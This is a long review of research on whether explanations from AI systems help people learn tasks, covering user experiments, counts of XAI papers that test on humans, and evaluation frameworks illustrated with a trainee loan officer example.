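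In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used this design with logic puzzles. They asked 124 people with degrees to put six objects in order using five clues, and showed them the solution after each puzzle. During the middle 20 minutes, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged.

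The 75 people who never asked for help went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute to 3.86, nearly doubling their speed through practice alone. Wu and colleagues then used everyone's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last one. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had used the AI and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. Errors in this kind of prediction cancel out across the whole sample, so the informative number is the gap between the two groups. That gap was 0.37, about a tenth of a typical final speed, which means that performance with the AI overstated what people could later do without it.

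It is less certain that the AI reduced learning, because people chose whether to ask for help and the weaker ones may have asked more. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. Speed rose by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, but the difference between the first and last figures is significant only by a lenient statistical test. On the final puzzles, the group that had had cheap help was as accurate as the others but took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

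Wu and colleagues found that the number of times people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, after controlling for initial ability. The share of time people spent working before asking weakly predicted improvement. The AI gave away parts of the answer without explaining anything, so the study is more informative about how to test for learning than about explanations.

### Learning nutrition from a simulated AI

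*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether explanations produce incidental learning. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and were asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat.

Each participant answered three different questions about each of eight facts. The first question was a pre-test, after which participants found out only whether they were right. The second was the intervention, where they might get help, and the third was a post-test. Gajos and Mamykina mixed up the 24 questions, so those about the same fact were not necessarily close together. They also randomly assigned each participant's facts to three treatments so that they could compare the treatments within the same person.

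Two of the treatments were baselines without AI. With minimal feedback, participants answered the intervention question and then saw only "Correct" or "Not quite", from which earlier research had found that people learn no more than from no feedback at all. With explanation feedback, they also saw the relevant fact, which the same research had found to be an effective way of teaching it. The remaining treatment was help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, and it differed between the three experiments:

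- The assistant recommended a meal and gave the fact before the participant answered.
- The participant answered, then saw the recommendation and the fact, and could change the answer.
- The assistant gave only the fact, and the participant had to work out which meal it favoured.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. Let p be the share of pre-test questions a person got right, and q the share they got right later, on the intervention questions for immediate benefit or on the post-test for learning. The score is (q − p)/(1 − p) when q is higher than p, and (q − p)/p when it is lower. Going from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect result.

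| What the assistant gave | Participants | Immediate benefit with AI | Learning with AI | Learning with minimal feedback | Learning with explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Both, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate decisions compared with minimal feedback (r = 0.22, 0.31 and 0.31, where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one). But when the assistant recommended a meal, people learned no more than with minimal feedback, even if they had answered first. When it gave only the explanation, they learned more than with minimal feedback (r = 0.23) and about as much as with explanation feedback. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the explanation-only experiment with 300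 new volunteers (the article also gives the number as 270) and reached the same conclusions.

They interpret this to mean that a recommendation lets people act without thinking about the explanation. Someone who reads only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrate has to look for the milk and draw the conclusion herself, which is close to self-explanation. They cite a similar result for navigation. People who could see their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but learned more without them.

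The simulated AI was always right, although participants had been told only that it was right most of the time. Every explanation contained a true and useful fact, which makes it more striking that participants did not learn from recommendations. Because the AI was never wrong, it is also unclear whether people who see only explanations would learn false information just as readily.

Gajos and Mamykina never compared the explanation-only design with the others in the same experiment. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the original explanation-only experiment were paid crowd workers. The replication used only volunteers, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the result. The screen layout might contribute, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the recommended answer in the others. People who enjoy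 mental effort gained more from seeing only the explanation, with a learning score of 0.388 compared with 0.255 for the rest.

The content of the explanations matters at least as much for XAI. They were facts about food and did not describe how a model had reached its answer. The equivalent for a trainee loan officer would be a sentence about why missed payments are a warning sign, which a list of SHAP scores would not explain.

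### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People can also learn from an AI that makes recommendations, if its explanations address what they would otherwise get wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates.

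An ordinary explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call unilateral, lists all the reasons for choosing pilates: it is gentle enough, it builds strength and flexibility, and Natalie can do it indoors in a group. A contrastive explanation begins with the answer many people would give, resistance training, and explains only why pilates is better. Resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. To predict the human answer, the researchers trained a separate model on choices other crowd workers had made without help.

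Participants worked through five cases alone, 14 with one kind of support, and five more alone. The simulated AI was right in about 71% of the supported cases, compared with roughly 30% for unaided people in earlier trials. The table gives scores on the last five cases, adjusted for differences in scores on the first five.

| Support during the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
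| None | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% |

Explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with the answer people were predicted to give taught them more than unilateral explanations did, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.60). That is less than half an extra correct answer out of five questions. It is unclear how much of the gain came from predicting people's mistakes, since the advantage over a randomly chosen contrast could be due to chance. A shorter explanation that mentions two options might produce much of the same gain.

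The comparisons with the group that had no AI are harder to trust. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who performed close to random, but they describe applying this rule only to the groups with AI. This could make all four of those groups look better than the group without AI. The study also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so it can't show whether unilateral explanations taught people anything more than the recommendations alone would have.

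Learning the task did not make people better at rejecting bad advice. They followed the AI 58% of the time when it was wrong, whether the explanation was unilateral or contrasted the advice with a predicted answer. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

### Explanations from existing XAI methods

The explanations about meals and exercises stated facts in sentences that a person could remember. Most XAI methods don't, so there is less reason to expect people to learn from them. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, tested four existing methods on 1,200 crowd workers, who sorted photographs of wild bees into three similar species. Participants labelled ten photographs alone, then ten with an AI, then ten more alone.

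A third of the participants saw only the AI's prediction, sometimes with its confidence level. The rest also saw an explanation. Two of the methods marked visual concepts as relevant or irrelevant to the prediction, and two showed the three most similar photographs from the training data. Every group did better with the AI, but no group did better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten. The explanations did not noticeably improve accuracy during the supported phase either.

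Some of the explanations increased over-reliance. Participants who saw only the prediction agreed with it 47% of the time when it was wrong. Among those who saw similar photographs, the figure was 63% with one method and 69% with the other. The three photographs shown with a wrong prediction seemed to support it, and someone who can't tell the species apart can't easily dispute it.

The participants had little incentive to learn, since they earned six cents for each set of tasks. They also got no outcome feedback and may have been tired by the last ten photographs. Half of the photographs were difficult for the model, which made it an unreliable source to learn from. Better conditions might have produced some learning, but the study gives reason not to assume that people will pick up a skill just from seeing a standard explanation.

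### Learning to predict a model

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used forward simulation to test how well people learn a model's behaviour, and varied how faithful the explanations were. The 200 participants predicted whether an AI would put a curve in class A or class B. The AI was imaginary and followed a simple rule. A curve belonged to class A if one short stretch of it contained a peak, and to class B if that stretch contained a valley. The rest of the curve had random bumps of about the same size, so the important stretch was hard to find by eye.

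A coloured band, made to look like feature attribution, marked the stretch that the AI had used but did not show whether a peak or a valley meant class A. Some participants saw the band in exactly the right place. For others, Baer and colleagues shifted it to overlap only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. Everyone made 20 predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each one, then made 20 more without seeing the answers.

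| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy on the last 20 | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, by 14.6 percentage points, but hardly changed between 70% and 55%. The result for 85% overlap is inconclusive, because accuracy could have been anywhere from almost 15 points lower than with a perfect explanation to slightly higher. Explanations seem to become useless for this purpose below some level of overlap, but the study can't locate that level precisely. A small gain in a faithfulness score might therefore make no difference to the people who use the explanation.

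Some participants worked out the rule and others never did, which the averages don't show. With a perfectly placed band, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the last 20 right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody got more than 15. So even complete faithfulness was not enough for more than half of the participants, although the rule was simple and they had just seen 20 examples with answers.

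Only 12 of those 23 successful participants could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues note that a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words, so some may have understood more than they could express. Participants' own sense of whether they understood was also unreliable. With 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted it barely better than chance.

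The coloured band stayed on the screen during the last 20 predictions, so participants showed that they had learned to use the explanations, but not that they could predict the model without them. Removing the band would not have solved this, because even someone who knew the rule would have struggled to find the right stretch. The AI was also always right, so f(x) and g(x), in the notation used earlier, were the same, and the experiment could not separate learning the model from learning the task.

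### Learning where a model goes wrong

A loan officer needs to know where f(x) and g(x) differ, because she should overrule the model on those applications. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 professionals a deliberately flawed model that predicted hourly bike rentals. The model was readable, with a plot for each input, but the researchers had trained it on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

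Participants worked through 16 cases with the model's predictions, its plots and outcome feedback. Half of them could also ask a chatbot about the plots, and the others could read a fixed list of questions and answers. They then predicted new cases without feedback, the chatbot or the list, though they apparently still had the plots. The model was wrong by 121 rentals on average and the participants by 99. Participants also had to pick, from six options, the range of an input where the model was badly wrong. They chose correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The chatbot made no detectable difference compared with the list.

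This suggests that people can learn some of a model's weaknesses in about an hour, but the study had no group without explanations and no group without feedback. Participants could also have beaten the model through common sense, because most people know that cyclists avoid strong wind. The questions about where the model was wrong are better evidence, since Kruschel and colleagues based the answers on this model's errors. Participants still failed to find the error in two out of three of these questions.

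### What wrong explanations teach

If people learn from explanations, they could also learn wrong rules from incorrect explanations. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always right, but one group saw explanations, written by a language model, that attributed features of the building to the wrong style.

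| Support | Correct on the last test | Change from the first test, in points | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Advice and right explanations | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, people who saw wrong explanations improved by 11 points, and their scores on the last test were not significantly worse than any other group's. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own afterwards. That conclusion relies partly on how far scores fell when the AI was removed. But a score raised by advice that is always right will fall a long way without it, even if the person has learned something, and the fall was almost as large for people who had seen advice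 with no explanation. Baer and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that wrong explanations harm independent performance.

There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected people's reasons. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders. People who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people who had seen only the advice, but their differences from the other two groups could be due to chance. Similarly, an officer might learn from a model which applications to refuse but pick up false reasons for refusing them. This would matter when she had to explain a decision to an applicant.

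Correct explanations did not add to what people gained from advice alone. The group that received them scored highest on the last test, but it had also started ahead, and both groups improved by about 14 points. Seeing twelve buildings with correct labels teaches people a little, even without explanations.

Wrong advice could do more damage than a wrong explanation of right advice. Spitzer and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people picked up a faulty AI's error patterns in medical diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues deliberately kept the advice in their own study correct, so they didn't test what happens when an AI gives a bad recommendation and a persuasive reason for it.

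### How long the learning lasts, and for whom

None of these experiments on explanations tested people again on a later day. The paid participants in the nutrition study typically finished in six minutes, those who predicted curves in about 12, and those who identified buildings in about 15. Someone who remembers a fact for five minutes may forget it by the next morning, so the results show immediate gains but not whether they last.

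Delayed tests of what people learn with general AI assistants have given conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises two studies. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In a study by Barcaui with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than those who had studied in the usual way.

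How people used the assistant may explain some of the conflict. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mainly to people who asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or online volunteers, who would probably never have to identify a bee or an Art Deco building again. A trainee loan officer might study the same explanation more carefully because getting better would help her career, or less carefully because she has many applications to finish that day. There is little direct evidence about professionals. The 42 people in the bike study had relevant work experience but were not experts in bike rentals, and the grandmasters who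 studied AlphaZero's moves had no comparison group.

Experts may also stand to lose more skill than they could gain. Buçinca and colleagues describe a company that stopped using its accounting software after years when it found that its accountants' skills had declined. An hour-long experiment can't detect such a slow decline or show whether better explanations would have prevented it.

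## Matching design and evaluation to the goal

Experiments that test people after removing the AI are rare, and most XAI papers contain no experiment on people. Estimates of the share that include one range from under 1% to about a fifth, depending largely on how the reviewers searched.

### How many papers test explanations on people

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a librarian refining a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers. They then narrowed the results in four steps:

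1. They searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". After leaving out reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English, they had 18,254.
2. They kept papers whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". That left 253.
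3. They read these papers and removed 16 that were off topic, such as philosophical arguments about explainability. That left 237.
4. They checked whether each paper had tested its method on people in any way. They found that 128 had and 109 had not.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, Suh had expected 30% or 40%.

The 0.7% figure counts all 18,001 papers removed in the second step as having tested nothing on people, but the team didn't read them. The second list of search terms doesn't include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study", a very common name for such an experiment. It would also have missed papers that described their experiments only in the main text. Other searches found more. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counts 220 papers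 with user studies from January 2012 to July 2022, including 84 from 2021 alone. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), which did search for "user study" and "participant", examined 97.

Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. They acknowledge that some papers that use explanations for scientific discovery may not need such a test, because experts can check the results directly. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that about one in five had involved users.

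Some of the tests were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Some simply asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Even if all 607 were among the 18,254, they would make up only about 3%. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most of the studies have serious weaknesses, such as poor reproducibility, no baseline or no placebo explanations, and that they poorly represent real users and settings.

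Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, rather than keywords, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers. By its answers, 11% of the papers included a user study, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11% gave a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. In a smaller check, about 19% of papers from a computer vision conference and about 20% from a language processing conference included a user study.

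The 88% agreement with the researchers comes from only 25 answers, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The researchers checked little more than one answer per question on average, so they can't tell which questions the model answers badly.

None of the 20 questions is about learning, trust or compliance. The only one about practical benefits is whether a paper demonstrates a concrete effect, and its examples are debugging, improving a model's performance and finding misleading correlations, which are mostly jobs for engineers. A paper that taught trainees to judge loans might get a "yes", but the audit wouldn't record that the benefit was learning. The audit still gives a rough upper limit on how many papers could have shown learning, because showing it requires testing people. If the coding is right, that limit is about 65 of the 617 papers.

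Even when researchers test people, they may not measure learning. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that most papers in medicine focus on understanding, trust and performance.

### A suitable test for each goal

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) notes that XAI has many goals, including effective teaching, and even more evaluation techniques, but no standard for choosing among them. The table lists what each of five goals might require from a bank using the loan model.

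| Goal | Explainee | Content | Timing | Outcome measure | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Engineer or loan officer | Where the model fails and how uncertain it is | Before release, then with each doubtful case | Model errors found; right and wrong advice accepted, counted separately | Officers accept more advice, but no more selectively |
| Compliance | Refused applicant or regulator | The reasons that actually determined the decision | By the legal deadline or on request | Whether the reasons hold up when someone reruns the model, and whether applicants can contest them | The model contradicts the reasons, or applicants can't tell what to dispute |
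| Discovery | Economist | Patterns that persist across models, including surprising ones | Before an independent test | Share of recorded hypotheses that pass the test | They pass no more often than hypotheses chosen without the explanation |
| Causal inference | Person planning a change in lending | The effect of a specific change, with the assumptions behind it | Before the change | Agreement with a randomised experiment | The predicted effect doesn't appear |
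| Learning | Trainee officer | Facts or comparisons that correct likely mistakes | During practice, then removed | Unaided accuracy on new cases, including after a delay | Trainees do no better than others who practised without the explanation |

The last column is based on an item in the checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues propose for XAI papers, which is whether any experiment could refute a paper's main claim. Some of the papers that Suh and colleagues marked as untested claimed that their method needed no experiment because it was explainable by design. Without a test on people, no result could count against that claim.

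Testing every design on people would be expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest first checking whether an automatic score predicts how well people do a particular task, then using the score for routine comparisons. For example, the bank could check whether officers catch more of the model's errors when explanations have higher faithfulness scores. If so, its engineers could use the score to choose among new designs. But they would have to repeat the check for each goal, since a score that predicts how many errors officers catch may not predict how much trainees learn.

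*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar where researchers tried to match evaluation measures to the uses of explanations. For auditing, the participants considered reliance irrelevant and prioritized whether the auditor understands the system and whether explanations are faithful, stable and cover enough cases. These choices make sense because an auditor isn't deciding whether to follow the model's advice. But the participants also wanted the auditor to report trusting the system. That is harder to defend, because an explanation that reveals discrimination should lower the auditor's trust.

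The seminar also recommended a stricter test for explanations meant to help experts improve a model. Researchers need to compare experts who see the explanations with experts who don't. Measuring the model before and after experts correct it isn't enough, because they might have found the same errors without the explanations.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much 12 qualities of explanations matter for different uses. Completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing but 3.34 for supporting decisions, where people may have less time to read. For learning about a domain, stability was rated highest (4.27) and novelty lowest (3.12).

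The low rating for novelty is surprising, since people can hardly learn from an explanation that contains nothing new to them. Perhaps participants were thinking of the word "surprising" in the definition of novelty, or preferred explanations that fitted what they knew. The ratings are opinions about imagined situations, so researchers can use them to choose which designs to compare, but not to determine which ones teach people more.

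### Where goals conflict

Some qualities of an explanation are hard to combine. Suppose the loan model approves one applicant and rejects another who is almost identical. An auditor needs explanations that reveal this inconsistency, so the explanations for the two applicants should differ as much as the model's behaviour does. An economist looking for lasting patterns in lending would prefer explanations that leave out such quirks. Liao and colleagues describe this as a possible conflict between faithfulness and stability. They also mention a conflict between novelty and coherence with what people already know. An officer may be able to check a familiar reason quickly, but the economist may learn more from one that contradicts her expectations.

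Maintaining trust in a model can conflict with improving it. Stumpf and colleagues warn that domain experts may lose trust when they see a model's errors. The seminar's proposed study of tumour images therefore includes only three mistakes in 20 images. The seminar's participants were unsure whether to tell people the model's real accuracy or a preset figure such as 95%. The model's accuracy in the study would be 85%, so the preset figure could keep trust high by misinforming people. That would undermine a test of whether people rely on the model appropriately.

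Saving effort can conflict with learning, as it seemed to in the nutrition experiments when the AI recommended a meal. A bank that judges explanations by how quickly officers process applications could therefore choose the ones officers learn least from.

### Two designs for training loan officers

Suppose the bank compares two designs for trainee loan officers. Half the applicants in its tests defaulted and half repaid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Design A shows the model's prediction with a short list of reasons. Design B asks the trainee to judge the application first, then explains her most likely mistake.

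| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with AI | 85% | 80% |
| Accuracy after its removal | 62% | 70% |

Design A is better by five points if the officers will always have the model, but design B is better by eight if they will have to work without it. A bank that measured only accuracy with the AI would choose A and might never find out how little its trainees had learned.

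Most jobs fall in between. Let w be the share of applications that an officer judges without the model. If the figures in the table remain stable, her overall accuracy in percent will be 85 − 23w with design A and 80 − 10w with design B. The two are equal when 13w = 5, so B is better if she makes more than about 38% of her decisions alone. This calculation treats all decisions as equally important. If the applications she judges alone are mostly unusual ones, where mistakes are more serious, B could be better at a smaller w.

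While training on 200 real applications, a trainee using design B makes ten fewer correct decisions than one using design A. Afterwards, the design B trainee makes eight more correct decisions for every 100 applications she judges alone, so she makes up the difference after 125.

Comparing only these two designs would still leave out the effect of practice. Suppose another group judges the same applications without AI, finds out the answers and reaches 66%. Trainees who used design B then score four points higher than those who only practised, and trainees who used design A score four points lower. The bank would also need to test everyone again some weeks later.

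Such a study would need about 550 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 62% and 70% at the usual significance level. If each trainee judges ten applications, that means at least 55 trainees per group, and probably more, because answers from the same person aren't fully independent. Detecting the five-point difference with the AI would take about 900 answers per group.

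### Starting from what people should be able to do

Advice to decide on goals first is not new. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) already made it the first guideline for designers and paired goals with ways to measure them. Kawakami and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure for learning goals. They take it partly from backward design, an approach to teaching developed by Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe, in which teachers choose the outcome first, then the test, then the material. The procedure has four steps:

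1. **Objectives.** Researchers and the people who will use the system agree on what a learner should be able to do.
2. **Measures.** They decide what behaviour would show that the learner can do it. Kawakami and colleagues suggest asking learners what they would do differently if the training had worked.
3. **Activities.** Only then do they design explanations or exercises.
4. **Revision.** They use the results to improve the activities, and change the objectives or measures if these turn out to be wrong.

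Kawakami and colleagues sketched two exercises for staff at the Allegheny County hotline. The first is meant to teach staff to rely on the tool appropriately. They make practice decisions about real past cases, combining their own judgement with the tool's prediction, and get immediate feedback. The second is meant to teach them to predict what the tool will do. They guess its score and find out how close they were, much as some screeners already did on their own. Success at the second exercise wouldn't show that someone had learned to rely on the tool appropriately.

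For a trainee loan officer, the objective might be to recognise applications whose risk the model underestimates. A month after training, the bank could test her by having her sort 40 past applications, including 20 with this error, without explanations. For training, she might practise on other applications shown with their outcomes. If she then flags every applicant with a short credit history, the bank could add practice examples of such applicants whose risk the model estimated correctly.

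Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty suggest using Bloom's taxonomy to define objectives. It classifies educational goals, from recalling facts to more demanding skills such as evaluation. Recalling that missed payments are a warning sign is easier than judging an applicant who has missed payments but also has a long, steady employment record. Testing the first skill reveals little about the second. They also recommend asking whether people have the time and motivation to learn, which would help the bank avoid building training that nobody uses.

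There is no evidence yet that this procedure leads to better explanations. The exercises were only sketches, and Kawakami and colleagues did not plan to fully develop or deploy training for the Allegheny tool. They expected work with staff to reveal a need for a fundamentally different kind of tool. The procedure is useful for revealing such needs, because a team that starts by designing an explanation may never ask whether people need a different system.

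Besides training time, the procedure requires practice cases with known outcomes, which are hard to get in lending. As Stumpf and colleagues point out, a bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If it trains officers only on approved applications, they get no feedback on the people whom earlier officers or models refused, and may learn to repeat those refusals.

People may also disagree about the objectives. A manager might want trainees to process applications quickly, while the trainees want to learn to judge them independently. The procedure reveals this disagreement but doesn't settle it.

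### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes requiring researchers to state exactly which decision an explanation should improve. It uses decision theory to describe a decision by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state and a score for every combination of action and state. In lending, the actions might be to approve or refuse an application, and the states might be that the applicant would repay or default. The simplest score is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

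Their standard of comparison is the perfectly rational decision-maker from Hullman's earlier work on experiments, who knows all the relevant probabilities. Let X be the application, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation calculated from them. If R is this decision-maker's average score when she has the information in brackets, then R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). The explanation doesn't improve her score because it only reprocesses information she already has. Any benefit to real people must therefore come from helping them use information they would otherwise miss or misunderstand.

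They define three values:

- The **theoretical value** is R(X) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the ideal decision-maker's score if she knows only how common each outcome is. It is the most she could gain by looking at the individual case.
- The **complementary value** is R(X) − R(H), where H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures how much useful information their decisions leave out.
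- The **behavioural value** is the difference in people's average score with and without the explanation, ideally measured in a randomised experiment.

Suppose the best possible use of the applications in the bank's test would give 90% accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so the theoretical value is 40 points. Suppose also that trainees who see only the model's prediction score 82%, and are wrong equally often about people who repay and people who default. The complementary value is then eight points. Design A, at 85%, has a behavioural value of three points, less than half of the possible improvement. Design B, at 80%, has a behavioural value of −2 points, so it is worse than giving no explanation.

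These values are for decisions made with the model present, but the bank could instead score the decisions trainees make after it removes the model. If trainees who had seen only predictions then scored 61%, design A would be worth one point and design B would be worth nine. The ranking still depends on which decision the bank wants to improve. The ideal decision-maker also can't help set a learning goal, because she already knows how every input relates to default.

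Calculating the first two values can show whether a study is worth running. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive, and the effects of explanations ranged from −2 to +1 points. People were poor at spotting fake reviews on their own, so explanations could improve their accuracy more. In the second experiment, most of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected.

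Guo and colleagues argue that their calculations would have predicted the weak results of the second experiment. That is plausible, but they made the calculations after they knew the results, and two experiments are too few to show how reliable such predictions are. In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The 95% intervals were 7 to 13 points for the real highlights and 3 to 10 for the random ones, so much of the benefit may not have come from the information in the highlights.

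The method needs known outcomes and enough data to estimate the ideal score. With images or text, almost every case is unique, so the calculation can memorise the answers and make the ideal decision-maker seem perfect. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar cases and testing the result on new data. An officer may also know something that isn't in the application, which would make the calculated limit too low. Guo and colleagues check for this by adding people's decisions to the recorded information and seeing whether the ideal score rises.

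A score that leaves out something important is harder to deal with. Jessica Hullman presented the proposal in a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, and several readers objected. One imagined an AI that rejects a loan applicant and explains that the applicant is trans and therefore has less job security. Because of this explanation, the loan officer approves the applicant. If the score depends only on repayment, the explanation may have made the decision worse, but the officer may reasonably think it made the decision better. Hullman agreed that a full account should also cover cases where researchers may have specified the decision problem wrongly. The bank could add fairness to the score, but it might not realise it needed to until it saw the explanation.

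Another reader argued that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may prefer a tool whose reasoning she can review, even if her decisions are less accurate with it. This objection is serious if only accuracy is scored. Guo and colleagues could include responsibility in the score, but someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

### Whether the goal has to come first

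Deciding on goals before developing methods could also slow down useful research. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss several versions of this objection. Researchers might build definitions around current methods that later prove misleading, or spend years on definitions when quick experiments would have helped people sooner. Deep learning also suggests that methods can precede theory, since researchers found neural network designs that worked well before they understood why.

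Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because researchers could see predictions improve on shared tests even without a theory. They expect more XAI methods to add to the confusion because XAI has no comparable measure.

This reply is convincing about the need for measures, but it doesn't show that every method needs a goal before anyone invents it. The mathematicians who studied knots used attribution for a purpose its inventors probably never considered. Moshkovitz and colleagues also don't ask researchers to stop developing methods. They mainly criticize methods presented as helping people with a task.

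Starting from the task can still produce a better design. A 2023 AIhub article describes a tool for matching submitted papers with reviewers. The tool highlights similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile without explaining the model, and it outperformed both an explanation of the model and no explanation. This is one example from a simplified setting, but a team that had set out to explain the model might not have tried highlighting passages.

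A researcher can develop a method before choosing its goal, as long as she chooses the goal before seeing the test results. Suppose she measures accuracy, trust, speed, satisfaction and learning, and the explanation affects none of them. If the measures are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will seem to show an effect. If she then presents that measure as the goal, readers can't tell that she would have accepted any of the other four.
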